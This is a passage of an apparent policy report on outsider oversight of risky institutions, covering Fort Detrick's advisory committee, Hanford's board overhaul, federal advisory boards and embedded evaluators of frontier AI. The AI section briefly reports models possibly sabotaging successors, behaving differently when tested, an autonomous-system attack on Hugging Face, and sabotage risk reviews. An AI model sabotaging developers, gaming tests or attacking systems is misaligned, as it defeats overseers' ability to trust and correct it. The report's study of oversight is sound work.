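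An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, saw the leak and reported it. Workers checked a few hours later, saw nothing and took no action. The employee contacted the base's safety manager the following week, this time with photographs, and commanders learned of the leak only then. Another day passed before anyone told state and local authorities.

USAMRIID said its tests had found no pathogens, but officials refused to release the test reports. For months they also would not say how many samples they had taken. They had taken five swabs, about a week after the leak and after it had rained. The number of swabs probably could not have helped an attacker, but residents could have used it to judge how much weight to give the negative result.

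The failure of the plant led to a larger problem. USAMRIID switched to a chemical system for treating its wastewater, and in July 2019 the CDC stopped its work with the most dangerous pathogens. The news spread slowly:

- **July 15, 2019:** The CDC issued its order. A newspaper report reposted by FluTrackers' *Fort Detrick lab shut down after failed safety inspection* indicates that the county health department heard around this time.
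- **August 2:** The Frederick News-Post reported the shutdown.
- **October:** Fort Detrick's commanders held a public meeting.
- **November:** The News-Post published a redacted copy of the CDC's findings, which said that the laboratory had "systematically failed" to ensure that staff followed safety procedures (Roll Call's *Army lab fights coronavirus and its own demons* (2020)). The CDC partly lifted the suspension the same month, according to the U.S. Army.
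- **March 2020:** USAMRIID told the advisory committee that it had resumed full operations.

Accounts conflict over who knew about the USAMRIID shutdown in July. County Executive Jan Gardner said that USAMRIID had contacted her, the county health department and two state health bodies, as its protocol required (National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Effect of USAMRIID shutdown on research at Fort Detrick unclear*). Maryland's members of Congress complained that the Army had never formally notified them and had delayed telling local officials (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Cardin, Trone Press Army for Answers on Shutdown* (2019)). City alderman Ben MacShane told FOX 5 DC that the city had "a LOT of questions" (*Top Army germ lab shut down after failing inspection*).

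It is unclear when the advisory committee learned of the shutdown. Its later agenda dates the shutdown to August 2019, when the newspaper reported it, rather than to the month of the order, which suggests that members may have learned of it from the press. This is weak evidence, because the agenda also gives the wrong year for the committee's own meeting.

Members of the Containment Laboratory Community Advisory Committee noted in the agenda for their January 2021 meeting (*CLCAC*, 2021) that they had received no information about laboratory incidents since the October 2019 meeting. USAMRIID had sent no annual incident reports since the shutdown, and in March 2020 it had told the committee that it would share nothing more about the environmental effects of the 2018 leak. The committee could put these refusals on its public agenda but could not compel the laboratory to answer.

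The committee also had trouble getting information from local officials. In 2020 it supported a state bill requiring certain high-containment laboratories in the county to register with the state. Federal rules already covered laboratories that handled pathogens on a special list, but others could work with close relatives of those pathogens without local firefighters or health officials knowing. When members later asked where these laboratories were, the county's emergency manager replied that he was not obligated to tell them. Emergency crews had the best claim to the locations, but without them the committee could hardly advise on the laboratories.

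In October 2023 the Containment Laboratory Community Advisory Committee was dealing with three resignations, approving minutes from the previous year, and still discussing its annual reports for 2019 to 2021. The latest meeting listed on its *Past Events* page took place in April 2024. State Senator Karen Lewis Young, one of the committee's first members, said in 2025 that she had found it "a challenge" to get information from Fort Detrick (Frederick County's *Public Invited to Provide Comment on Fort Detrick’s Air Quality Permit Application* (2025)).

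Questions about who was informed also arose at another Fort Detrick laboratory, a civilian one that had halted work for safety reasons. A letter published by the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen (2026) asked when the halt had ended and whether federal health officials had informed local authorities.

### Institutional review entities under the 2026 policy

The July 2026 policy on high-risk biology adds another committee at the laboratory, the "institutional review entity", which assesses proposals before the national body does. If the government funds the project, the entity also checks at least once a year that the safety plan is still adequate.

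The review entity needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. The U.S. government encourages institutions to add people from the local community and from the biosafety committee, but doesn't require either. Members must have no conflict of interest in the research they review. Institutions must protect sensitive information that members see, for example with nondisclosure agreements.

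| | Biosafety committee under current NIH rules | Review entity under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Five or more members who have the necessary expertise between them | At least five members with life science expertise |
| Outsiders | At least two people unaffiliated with the institution | Community members encouraged |
| Main question | What precautions does the work need? | Could the work produce a dangerous result, and is the benefit worth the risk? |
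| Public record | Posted minutes and roster | Records that show compliance, with no duty to publish them |

The more dangerous a project might be, the less the rules guarantee outsiders a role in reviewing it. Fear of leaks is a weak reason for this, as it was in the bird flu review. The policy already allows nondisclosure agreements, which would bind residents as firmly as professors.

Outsiders will still have some role. The new policy leaves other federal rules in place, so a project that involves genetic modification would normally also go to the biosafety committee. The committee's two outside members could question the containment, but it would be mainly up to the review entity to decide whether the experiment should be done at all.

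A university that wanted community members on its review entity could appoint the outsiders from its biosafety committee, who already know the procedures. Much of what they discuss on that committee ends up in public minutes. As delegates chosen by the university to serve on the review entity, however, they could sign a nondisclosure agreement that would prevent them from telling their neighbors why they supported a project.

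Institutions have 180 days from the policy's issue to set up these entities. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the policy is dated July 20, but the White House released it on July 28. Either date puts the deadline in the second half of January 2027. The policy is inconsistent about who must comply. One passage requires an entity only at institutions that propose or support potentially dangerous research, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal money for the life sciences. Under the broader reading, many colleges that will never propose such research would still have to set up a committee.

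### Are one or two outsiders a token presence?

Critics can point out that insiders are able to outvote outside members. On a committee of five with two outside members, the three insiders win any vote on which they agree, and larger committees may still have only two outsiders. At the Nova Southeastern meeting, the outside member was one of six voters. The institution also appoints the whole committee, so it can avoid people who are likely to object.

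Community members can also contribute in ways that don't appear in the votes. A member might ask a question that leads a researcher to add a precaution, after which everyone votes yes. Researchers might also explain their plans more carefully because they know an outsider will read them. Both effects are plausible, but the posted minutes described above do not show either. Minutes would often omit them anyway, because NIH does not require institutions to record who made which remark.

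The Cambridge board changed what the city required of its laboratories, but it is a poor guide to what a lone outsider can do. Outsiders held every seat and had four months to study one question while a moratorium held up the research. An outside member of a biosafety committee may have an evening to review several projects and no allies on the committee.

The 2018 leak is a better argument for involving outsiders. Fort Detrick acted because a scientific institute's employee, who had no part in running the plant, saw the problem and complained again when nothing happened. The employee needed persistence and a camera, but no knowledge of Ebola. Unlike this employee, who could see the tank, a committee member usually sees only the documents that a researcher has submitted.

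For now, the charge of tokenism is fair with regard to votes but unproven otherwise. The posting rule has made the charge easier to investigate. Minutes must list who attended and what the committee decided, so a researcher could compare how often the committee asked for changes with and without an outside member present. The comparison would have to account for the kind of project, since a committee may take more care to have outside members present when it expects a difficult one.

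## Who appoints, directs and can end these bodies

Fort Detrick's laboratories could refuse to answer the Frederick committee, but they did not choose its members or call its meetings. Federal boards usually have less independence. The agency that a board advises, or the administration that agency belongs to, appoints the members, approves the agenda, pays for the meetings and renews the charter, and it can delay any of these steps. These powers do not depend on secrecy rules, so a member with a clearance and a legal right to the files can lose influence as easily as a resident who reads only public reports.

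### Agenda and budget

The first members of the Hanford board joined on the condition that it could set its own agenda. By 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) was proposing the board's work plan, and the board's leaders met each spring to discuss it, according to the Hanford Advisory Board's *FY2026 HAB Work Plan* (2025). The leaders could still ask for changes, but an agency that writes the first draft can leave out an awkward subject without having to refuse a request to discuss it. Choosing the speakers has a similar effect, as Michael Osterholm complained after the 2012 bird flu review.

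The same work plan made support for the board's meetings "contingent upon available resources". The board was supposed to meet quarterly, but the government shutdown in late 2025 kept it from meeting as often as it wanted. Nobody aimed the shutdown at the board, but it had no means of carrying on without federal support. A budget can also be used more selectively. For fiscal year 2007, the Department of Labor left the radiation board's technical contractor out of its budget request. Without that money, the members could still have met, but they would have had nobody to check the government's calculations for them.

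### Missing appointments at Hanford

Hanford board members serve two-year terms, and Department of Energy (DOE) headquarters must approve each member. In 2017 the terms of about half the members expired before headquarters had approved replacements or renewals. On August 21 DOE announced a full board meeting for September 6 and 7, which it then cancelled in a notice titled *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board, Hanford* (2017).

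DOE headquarters had not acted on more than a third of the Hanford Advisory Board's positions (ExchangeMonitor, *Hanford Advisory Board Meeting Canceled*, 2017). The pending paperwork covered 18 renewals and five new members. DOE said only that it was still "finalizing the membership". The board went three months without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to do business (ExchangeMonitor, *Hanford Advisory Board Reconstituted After Months Without Quorum*).

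The Hanford Advisory Board had last met in June. When it met again, its agenda included a 45-day review of cleanup operations, which the new acting head of the cleanup office had ordered after taking over in June (ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Advisory Board to Meet This Week*). Much of that review probably took place while the board could not meet. Slow paperwork silences a board as effectively as a deliberate refusal, even if no one intends it to.

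The problem recurred in 2025, although headquarters had plenty of notice. The board had asked for applications by December 6, 2024, for terms beginning October 1, 2025, according to FOX41 Yakima's *New board members needed to advise on Hanford cleanup*. By October 1, DOE had not approved the new members or some of the continuing ones.

The roster that the Hanford Advisory Board (2025) issued two weeks later listed no primary member for 15 of the board's 28 seats for organizations, and ten of those 15 had no alternate either. It named only five people for the ten seats open to the general public. The empty seats included those of Benton County, the cities of Richland, Kennewick and Pasco, and the Nez Perce Tribe. Some of these organizations may not have nominated anyone; the roster does not distinguish them from those waiting for approval.

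The board told the other chairs in slides that people awaiting approval could attend subcommittees and help with early drafts, but could not participate fully in board meetings (Department of Energy, 2026). The remaining members still issued advice. In January 2026, DOE, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Washington State's Department of Ecology jointly advertised for more volunteers (Hanford Advisory Board, 2026).

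By May, the board's chair, Susan Coleman, was warning that "on Oct. 1 we won't have a board", because the remaining members were all waiting for approval too. Kelly Snyder, the board's designated federal officer, acknowledged that reviews were taking longer and said approvals were on their way for Hanford and Savannah River (Beaver (2026), in *Hanford advisory group warns membership delays may jeopardize its work*). DOE announced a different board three months later.

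### The August 2026 reorganization

Ray Geimer, who manages DOE's Hanford office, told the board about the change at its meeting in Richland on August 12, 2026. DOE had discussed it internally for months, but the board had not heard of it before then, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE plans to shrink Hanford board; state blasts move*.

| | Old board | Board planned from October 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
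| Size | 38 seats, or about 70 people with alternates | About 20 people |
| Whom members represent | 28 seats for organizations and 10 for the public | Only themselves |
| Tribal governments | Seats for the Yakama Nation, the Nez Perce Tribe and the Umatilla confederation | Nonvoting liaisons |
| Who receives the advice | DOE, EPA and the state | DOE |

DOE announced the last change in a letter of the same date. It said that within 60 days it would revoke the memorandum of understanding about the board that it had signed with EPA and the state in June 2008. DOE wrote that the three agencies had tried for several months to revise the memorandum without reaching agreement, but that it was open to negotiating a new one. The state therefore knew that DOE wanted changes, even if the board did not know.

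It is less clear who will choose the members. In Frost's *DOE overhauls the longtime Hanford Nuclear Reservation advisory board* (2026), Anna King, a reporter who has covered Hanford for almost 20 years, said that DOE and the White House would select them. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026) also reports that the White House will choose. DOE did not mention the White House in its public announcement. Geimer told the board that DOE was reviewing 25 potential members. If those were the only candidates, most would get a seat, so the important choice was whom to put on the list.

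### Reasons and objections

The Department of Energy (DOE) gave three main reasons for the new board in *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community* (2026). The board would involve more of the people who live closest to Hanford, match the seven other cleanup boards, and comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) and the boards' shared charter.

The second reason is accurate, since Hanford's was the only cleanup board whose members represented organizations. The third is hard to assess because DOE did not name any rule the old board had broken. That board had worked under the same law since 1994.

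The first reason has some merit, because a resident who belongs to no organization could previously compete for ten seats and can now compete for about 20. But Benton County and three of the area's cities had no one on the board in October 2025, and DOE did not need to redesign the board to fill seats for which it had candidates. People who live farther away also have a stake, because the Columbia River flows past Hanford and on into Oregon. Simone Anter, a lawyer for the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper, told King that everyone in the region was "downwind and downstream".

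Coleman considered the change positive for a board that was slow and often stymied, and said everyone could stay involved. She was one of the board's public members, and the new model keeps public seats. She had also spent months asking headquarters to approve people. If DOE fills all 20 seats, the smaller board may well be more useful than a 38-seat board that it leaves half empty.

Nikolas Peterson, who directs the watchdog group Hanford Challenge and was an alternate on the old board, called the new one a "DOE-controlled forum" without labor voices or independent organizations. That is partly an overstatement, because DOE could still appoint a union member, but the union could not choose, instruct or replace that person. Members who sit as individuals have only their own time and knowledge, without an organization to supply staff research or complain publicly if DOE ignores their advice.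 They also depend on DOE for reappointment.

The tribes lose more than the other groups because they are sovereign governments that dealt with DOE through their own representatives. A Yakama member whom DOE appoints as an individual cannot speak for the Yakama Nation, and the liaisons, who can speak for their governments, have no vote.

State officials objected mainly to losing the board's advice. In a statement to ExchangeMonitor, Washington's Department of Ecology said the change resulted from years of "decide-announce-defend" decisions by DOE. The state will no longer receive a position that unions, cities, tribes and environmental groups have worked out together, though residents can still write to it. Tom Sicilia of Oregon's energy department, a board member speaking for himself, also regretted the loss of "coalition building".

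The public may also learn less about the site. Journalists often first heard about problems at Hanford at board meetings, King said in the radio interview published under Frost's byline, and fewer members could mean fewer questions. Susan Leckband, who helped lead the board for nearly two decades, doubted that anyone would ask hard questions under the new arrangement or that DOE would answer them.

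The Department of Energy (DOE) had still not announced the new Hanford board members by late November. Its news page, *Learn more about Advisory & Citizen Boards*, lists a virtual meeting on November 10 between the boards' chairs and Tim Walsh, the head of the cleanup office, but no Hanford appointments. The old structure was due to end on October 1, so Hanford may have gone almost two months without a working board, or DOE may have appointed members without publicizing it.

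### The biosecurity board's charter

DOE can change the Hanford board because no statute requires that board to exist. Congress does require the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which reviewed the bird flu papers, but that board has still had little work.

The board's last listed meeting was on November 21, 2024. The gap since then is not unusual for this board, since the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lists no meetings for a longer period, between May 2017 and January 2020. The list is incomplete, as it omits the closed session of March 2012 on the bird flu papers. The board's charter calls for about three meetings a year, at the discretion of an NIH employee.

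This time, the government did more in the meantime. It suspended funding for the riskiest experiments, wrote a new policy and ordered a new national review body. The board's current assignment, on AI models and data that could help someone design a pathogen, still refers to the 2024 policy, which the government has replaced.

The charter may have lapsed. The health department filed it on April 7, 2024, and it was due to expire after two years unless renewed. On September 1, 2026, NIH's page still showed the 2024 version. The department may have renewed the charter without updating the page. If it did not renew the charter, the board still exists in law but cannot meet, because FACA requires a charter to be on file before the board can meet.

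The board has only five voting members, though its charter allows up to 25 and sets no minimum. A quorum is a majority of the members actually appointed, so three people would be enough if nobody had a conflict of interest. Members may stay after their terms expire until the Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints a successor.

Those two rules would have prevented the Hanford board's trouble in 2017. They also make neglect easier to overlook, because the board can still act if the Secretary leaves 20 seats empty. Advice from three or four people on research in virology, security and public health would be valid but would draw on far less expertise than the charter provides for.

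### The radiation board's missing year

The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health has stronger legal rights than any other body described so far, including the right to any information it considers relevant. It met in October and December 2024, then did not hold another full meeting for a year.

At the October meeting, two members, Arthur Frank and David Pompa, were in "listening mode", meaning they could hear the discussion but not take part, according to NIOSH's *Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health Meeting #160* (2024). Pompa is one of the board's three lay members, all retired nuclear workers. Paul Ziemer, a former chair, objected to "the sort of censorship" that had kept a colleague out of a work group on the Savannah River Site. The group had reached a decision but held it back until the dispute was over, and reviews of individual claims were also on hold.

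Rashaun Roberts, the board's designated federal officer, said officials had not fully resolved the matter. She did not explain why the two members could not speak. Other members were unsure what they could do outside meetings, and James Lockey asked that government lawyers explain their written advice on this to the whole board.

After December 2024, the full board did not meet again until December 18, 2025, when it held a 48-minute telephone meeting and spent most of it choosing dates for 2026. NIOSH's *Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health Meeting #162* (2025) records two reasons Roberts gave for the gap. Membership problems had affected the board's ability to meet, and officials had settled the last of them, involving the chair, Henry Anderson, and the worker member Bradley Clawson, only the day before the meeting. Meetings, even those of work groups with three or four members,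 also needed approval from both the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Health and Human Services.

Roberts did not say what the membership problems were or who had caused them. Nothing in the transcripts suggests that officials were punishing the board for its advice. But the board could not end the delay itself, and Anderson said that members had communicated little even with each other because they knew little about what was happening.

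The lost time set the work back. One work group, on reactors at Argonne National Laboratory-West in Idaho, had to hear a 2020 presentation again. Two of its members had retired, and its new chair, Ziemer, had not been in the group before. After a year, NIOSH had no new evaluations of workers' petitions to present.

The new approval steps remained in place. Lori Marion-Moss, who runs NIOSH's dose reconstruction program, said meeting documents now needed additional reviews before anyone could post them. Roberts told members that all the dates they had just chosen were tentative. The board did resume its work and heard from the Pinellas petitioners in August 2026.

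### Local bodies in France and Sweden

France and Sweden also establish local nuclear bodies by national law, though they differ in what members may see. At France's secret military nuclear sites, the law provides for information commissions made up of officials, local politicians, and representatives of associations and workers. The prefect, who represents the national government in the area, chairs each commission, so the government that depends on the site also leads the discussion. The commission receives information about the site's effects on health and the environment, but not defense secrets, which gives its members roughly the same access as members of an American cleanup board.

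Sweden has local safety boards in municipalities with major civilian nuclear facilities. The national government appoints the members, who are mostly local politicians proposed by the municipality. Under Sweden's Act on Nuclear Activities, the operator must give the board insight into its work on safety and radiation protection and, on request, supply information and documents and let members into the plant. The board's job is to inform the public, and it cannot order the operator to change anything. As a public authority, it must also follow Sweden's secrecy law, which can keep details such as a plant's security arrangements confidential.

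The Swedish model gives the operator less control than DOE has over the cleanup boards. The operator must answer the members' questions but doesn't choose the members, and the municipality has a say in who they are. Members still depend on the national government for their appointments, and the model has not been tested with weapons secrets.

### Whether a statute protects a board

A statute protects a board from some changes. DOE used an announcement and a letter to replace the Hanford board's organizational seats. The health department could not drop the workers' perspective from the radiation board that way, or cancel the board's right to information, because Congress wrote both into law.

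A board that cannot meet can make little use of a right to records. The biosecurity board's charter does not require the Secretary to fill every seat, and the radiation board went a year without full meetings despite its statute. The same problem affects a more powerful body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts oversee safety at DOE's nuclear weapons sites. By law the president appoints its five members, but it lost its quorum in January 2025 and had one member left by late October. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, a departing member had delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from DOE. The law therefore kept an office running, although the board could not take some formal actions.

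Some boards without a statute fared better over the same period. The Nevada cleanup board held full meetings in June and September 2025 and received a reply from DOE within two months. Oak Ridge's board welcomed four new members in March 2026. Both boards belong to the same chartered committee as Hanford's, so the charter alone cannot explain Hanford's difficulties. Agencies usually keep boards they find useful, but can let even a statutory board sit idle if they lose interest in it.

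A board that stops meeting also seems more likely to resume if people are waiting for its decisions. The law gives the radiation board a formal role in deciding petitions, so when it stops working, specific people can complain that their cases have stopped too. The government could rewrite its policy on dangerous pathogens without a recommendation from the biosecurity board. This difference may help explain why the radiation board was meeting again by the end of 2025 while the biosecurity board had no new meeting listed. Two boards are too few to prove this, and the radiation board's claimants still had to wait a year.

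## What is withheld in frontier AI risk review and who sees it

The bodies described so far mostly needed records from a government agency or a laboratory working for one. In frontier AI, private companies hold most of the evidence. They decide which outsiders see it and negotiate the contracts that determine what those outsiders can publish.

### What a review examines

In a frontier AI risk review, evaluators assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Often the developer first writes a risk report arguing that a particular danger is low, and the reviewers then test the argument. METR, a nonprofit, has reviewed several such reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For a 2025 pilot report, METR listed the kinds of evidence Anthropic cited, including test results, an audit of the model's alignment (whether it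 behaves as its developers intend), experiments on models trained to misbehave, and the behavior of models already in use.

Outsiders can run some tests on a publicly available model, but they need more access to study how a company trained it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late. Companies use models internally long before release, and a misaligned one might sabotage its successor during that time. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo's example is the 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo wanted to do embedded evaluation itself, but the timing problem exists whoever does the testing.

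Outside reviewers can find errors in a developer's evidence, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Someone with no technical training could understand the miscounted answer once a reviewer had pointed it out.

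### Reasons for withholding evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The withheld material falls into five rough groups.

| Material | Reason for withholding it | Main restriction | Who could release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers about weapons | They could help someone build one | Nondisclosure agreements, or classification if they contain state secrets | The company, or the government if classified |
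| Security details, such as how monitors catch misbehavior | An attacker could get around the defenses | Nondisclosure agreements | The company |
| Training methods, model designs and computing power | Rivals could copy them | Trade secret law and contracts | The company |
| Results from unreleased models | They reveal what the company can do | Contracts with evaluators | The company |
| Classified government tests | They could harm national security | Classification rules | The government |

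Unlike Restricted Data, most of this material is therefore the company's to release if it chooses.

Commercial and safety reasons for redaction can overlap. Anthropic told METR that its redactions in one report were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information keeps rivals from benefiting, and also serves safety if AI is already advancing too fast, as Anthropic's chief executive thinks. Outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular redaction.

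### Secrecy by contract

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outside testers. The testers signed nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. The contracts treated as confidential the outputs of unreleased models and anything the testers created or discovered by using them. A tester's finding about such a model was therefore confidential from the start, much as new weapons data is "born classified". But OpenAI could approve publication in writing, and this rule no longer covered a model once the company released it.

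One clause made the contract's terms confidential too, so a tester could need permission even to explain the restrictions. Another ended the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. That is much shorter than the limit of up to 25 years for most classified information, but a company may have replaced the model several times by then.

The contracts also allowed disclosures required by law or court order, although the tester had to try to limit them. A legislature could therefore open many of these files by requiring disclosure, without changing the rules for state secrets.

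### METR's access to Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team members are embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems or staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR and that six METR employees take part.

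A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes more of the terms. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the contents.

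Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. The reported terms also include no requirement that anyone at Anthropic respond to METR's findings.

METR published its first major assessment from inside Anthropic on November 5. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised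 by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, so the public received these conclusions without that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is far broader than the categories in the October announcement. The work began two months before that announcement, so an earlier agreement may have applied. METR was still able to say that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

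Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged the redactions in an Anthropic risk report justified on balance. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of a later report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted, no further redacted information was important to that report's conclusions. The November assessment was probably harder to publish because it concerned evidence of how a company speeds up its research, which its rivals would want.

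METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speedup from AI at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but only someone who had read both versions could see how close that estimate was to double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

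One trusted reader is a limited safeguard when experts may interpret the same data differently. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments. The November assessment supports her concern, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The biosecurity board was similarly split over Fouchier's bird flu paper, and the public would have heard only one conclusion if a single team had reviewed it.

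### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have employee-like access there too. On November 16 the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

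| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers analyze model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff |
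| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | Versions of the model, plus training and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks with a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected internal tests |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in the most detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

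OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. That is a serious gap if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings and hears disputes that executives have not resolved. Transluce does not mention whether the committee must reply publicly.

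Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

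The rules for Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff may discourage warnings. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). At Fort Detrick, officials learned the extent of a leak because someone outside the chain of command kept complaining. An unapproved OpenAI employee with a similar worry could contact Apollo but could not discuss it in substance without OpenAI's knowledge.

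Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work for OpenAI.

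The AI assessors can tell the public more than the citizens' technical team on chemical weapons could tell the Dialogue. But the Dialogue's members had helped write the evaluation criteria, whereas the public had no part in choosing the AI assessors or their questions.

### Government testing

The US and UK governments also test frontier models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), both formerly called AI Safety Institutes. They choose their own staff, so a company can't pick the testers, but it can still influence what they see. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as final release candidates. It named both institutes among the organizations it worked with. OpenAI said it reported testers' findings in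 its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, "where possible and relevant". OpenAI therefore decides how much of a finding to include, and it described no duty to act on one.

Nuclear weapons are a special case because a company's staff can't check a model's answers against secret weapons data. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had developed a filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy's weapons agency, to distinguish worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to read. If a test produced weapons data, the result could be Restricted Data, and Anthropic could not decide on its own to publish it.

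### State disclosure and audit laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but those reports are exempt from California's public records law.

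New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, so these companies will no longer be able to decide whether any outsider checks their work. However, confirming that a company followed its framework does not show that the framework is adequate, and Cotra worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science.

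### The biosecurity board's AI assignment

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity still has an assignment covering datasets and AI models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. It has probably produced no report, because it would normally need a full meeting to adopt one and has listed no full meetings since November 2024. Even an active board would have trouble with this assignment, because it has no right to an AI company's records.

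### Lay members and elected representatives

None of these arrangements appears to include a lay member. Anthropic states that evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, which is sensible for people who have to find flaws in a training run but excludes most of the public. OpenAI's four assessors are professional research organizations, and the company's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. A director might have no technical training, but would sit on the committee to govern the organization, not as a member of the public.

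OpenAI has other outside advisers. In 2025 it mentioned a network of physicians, an expert council on well-being and "collective alignment" projects, which collect public views on how models should behave. Participants in those projects give advice but don't review restricted evidence about risk.

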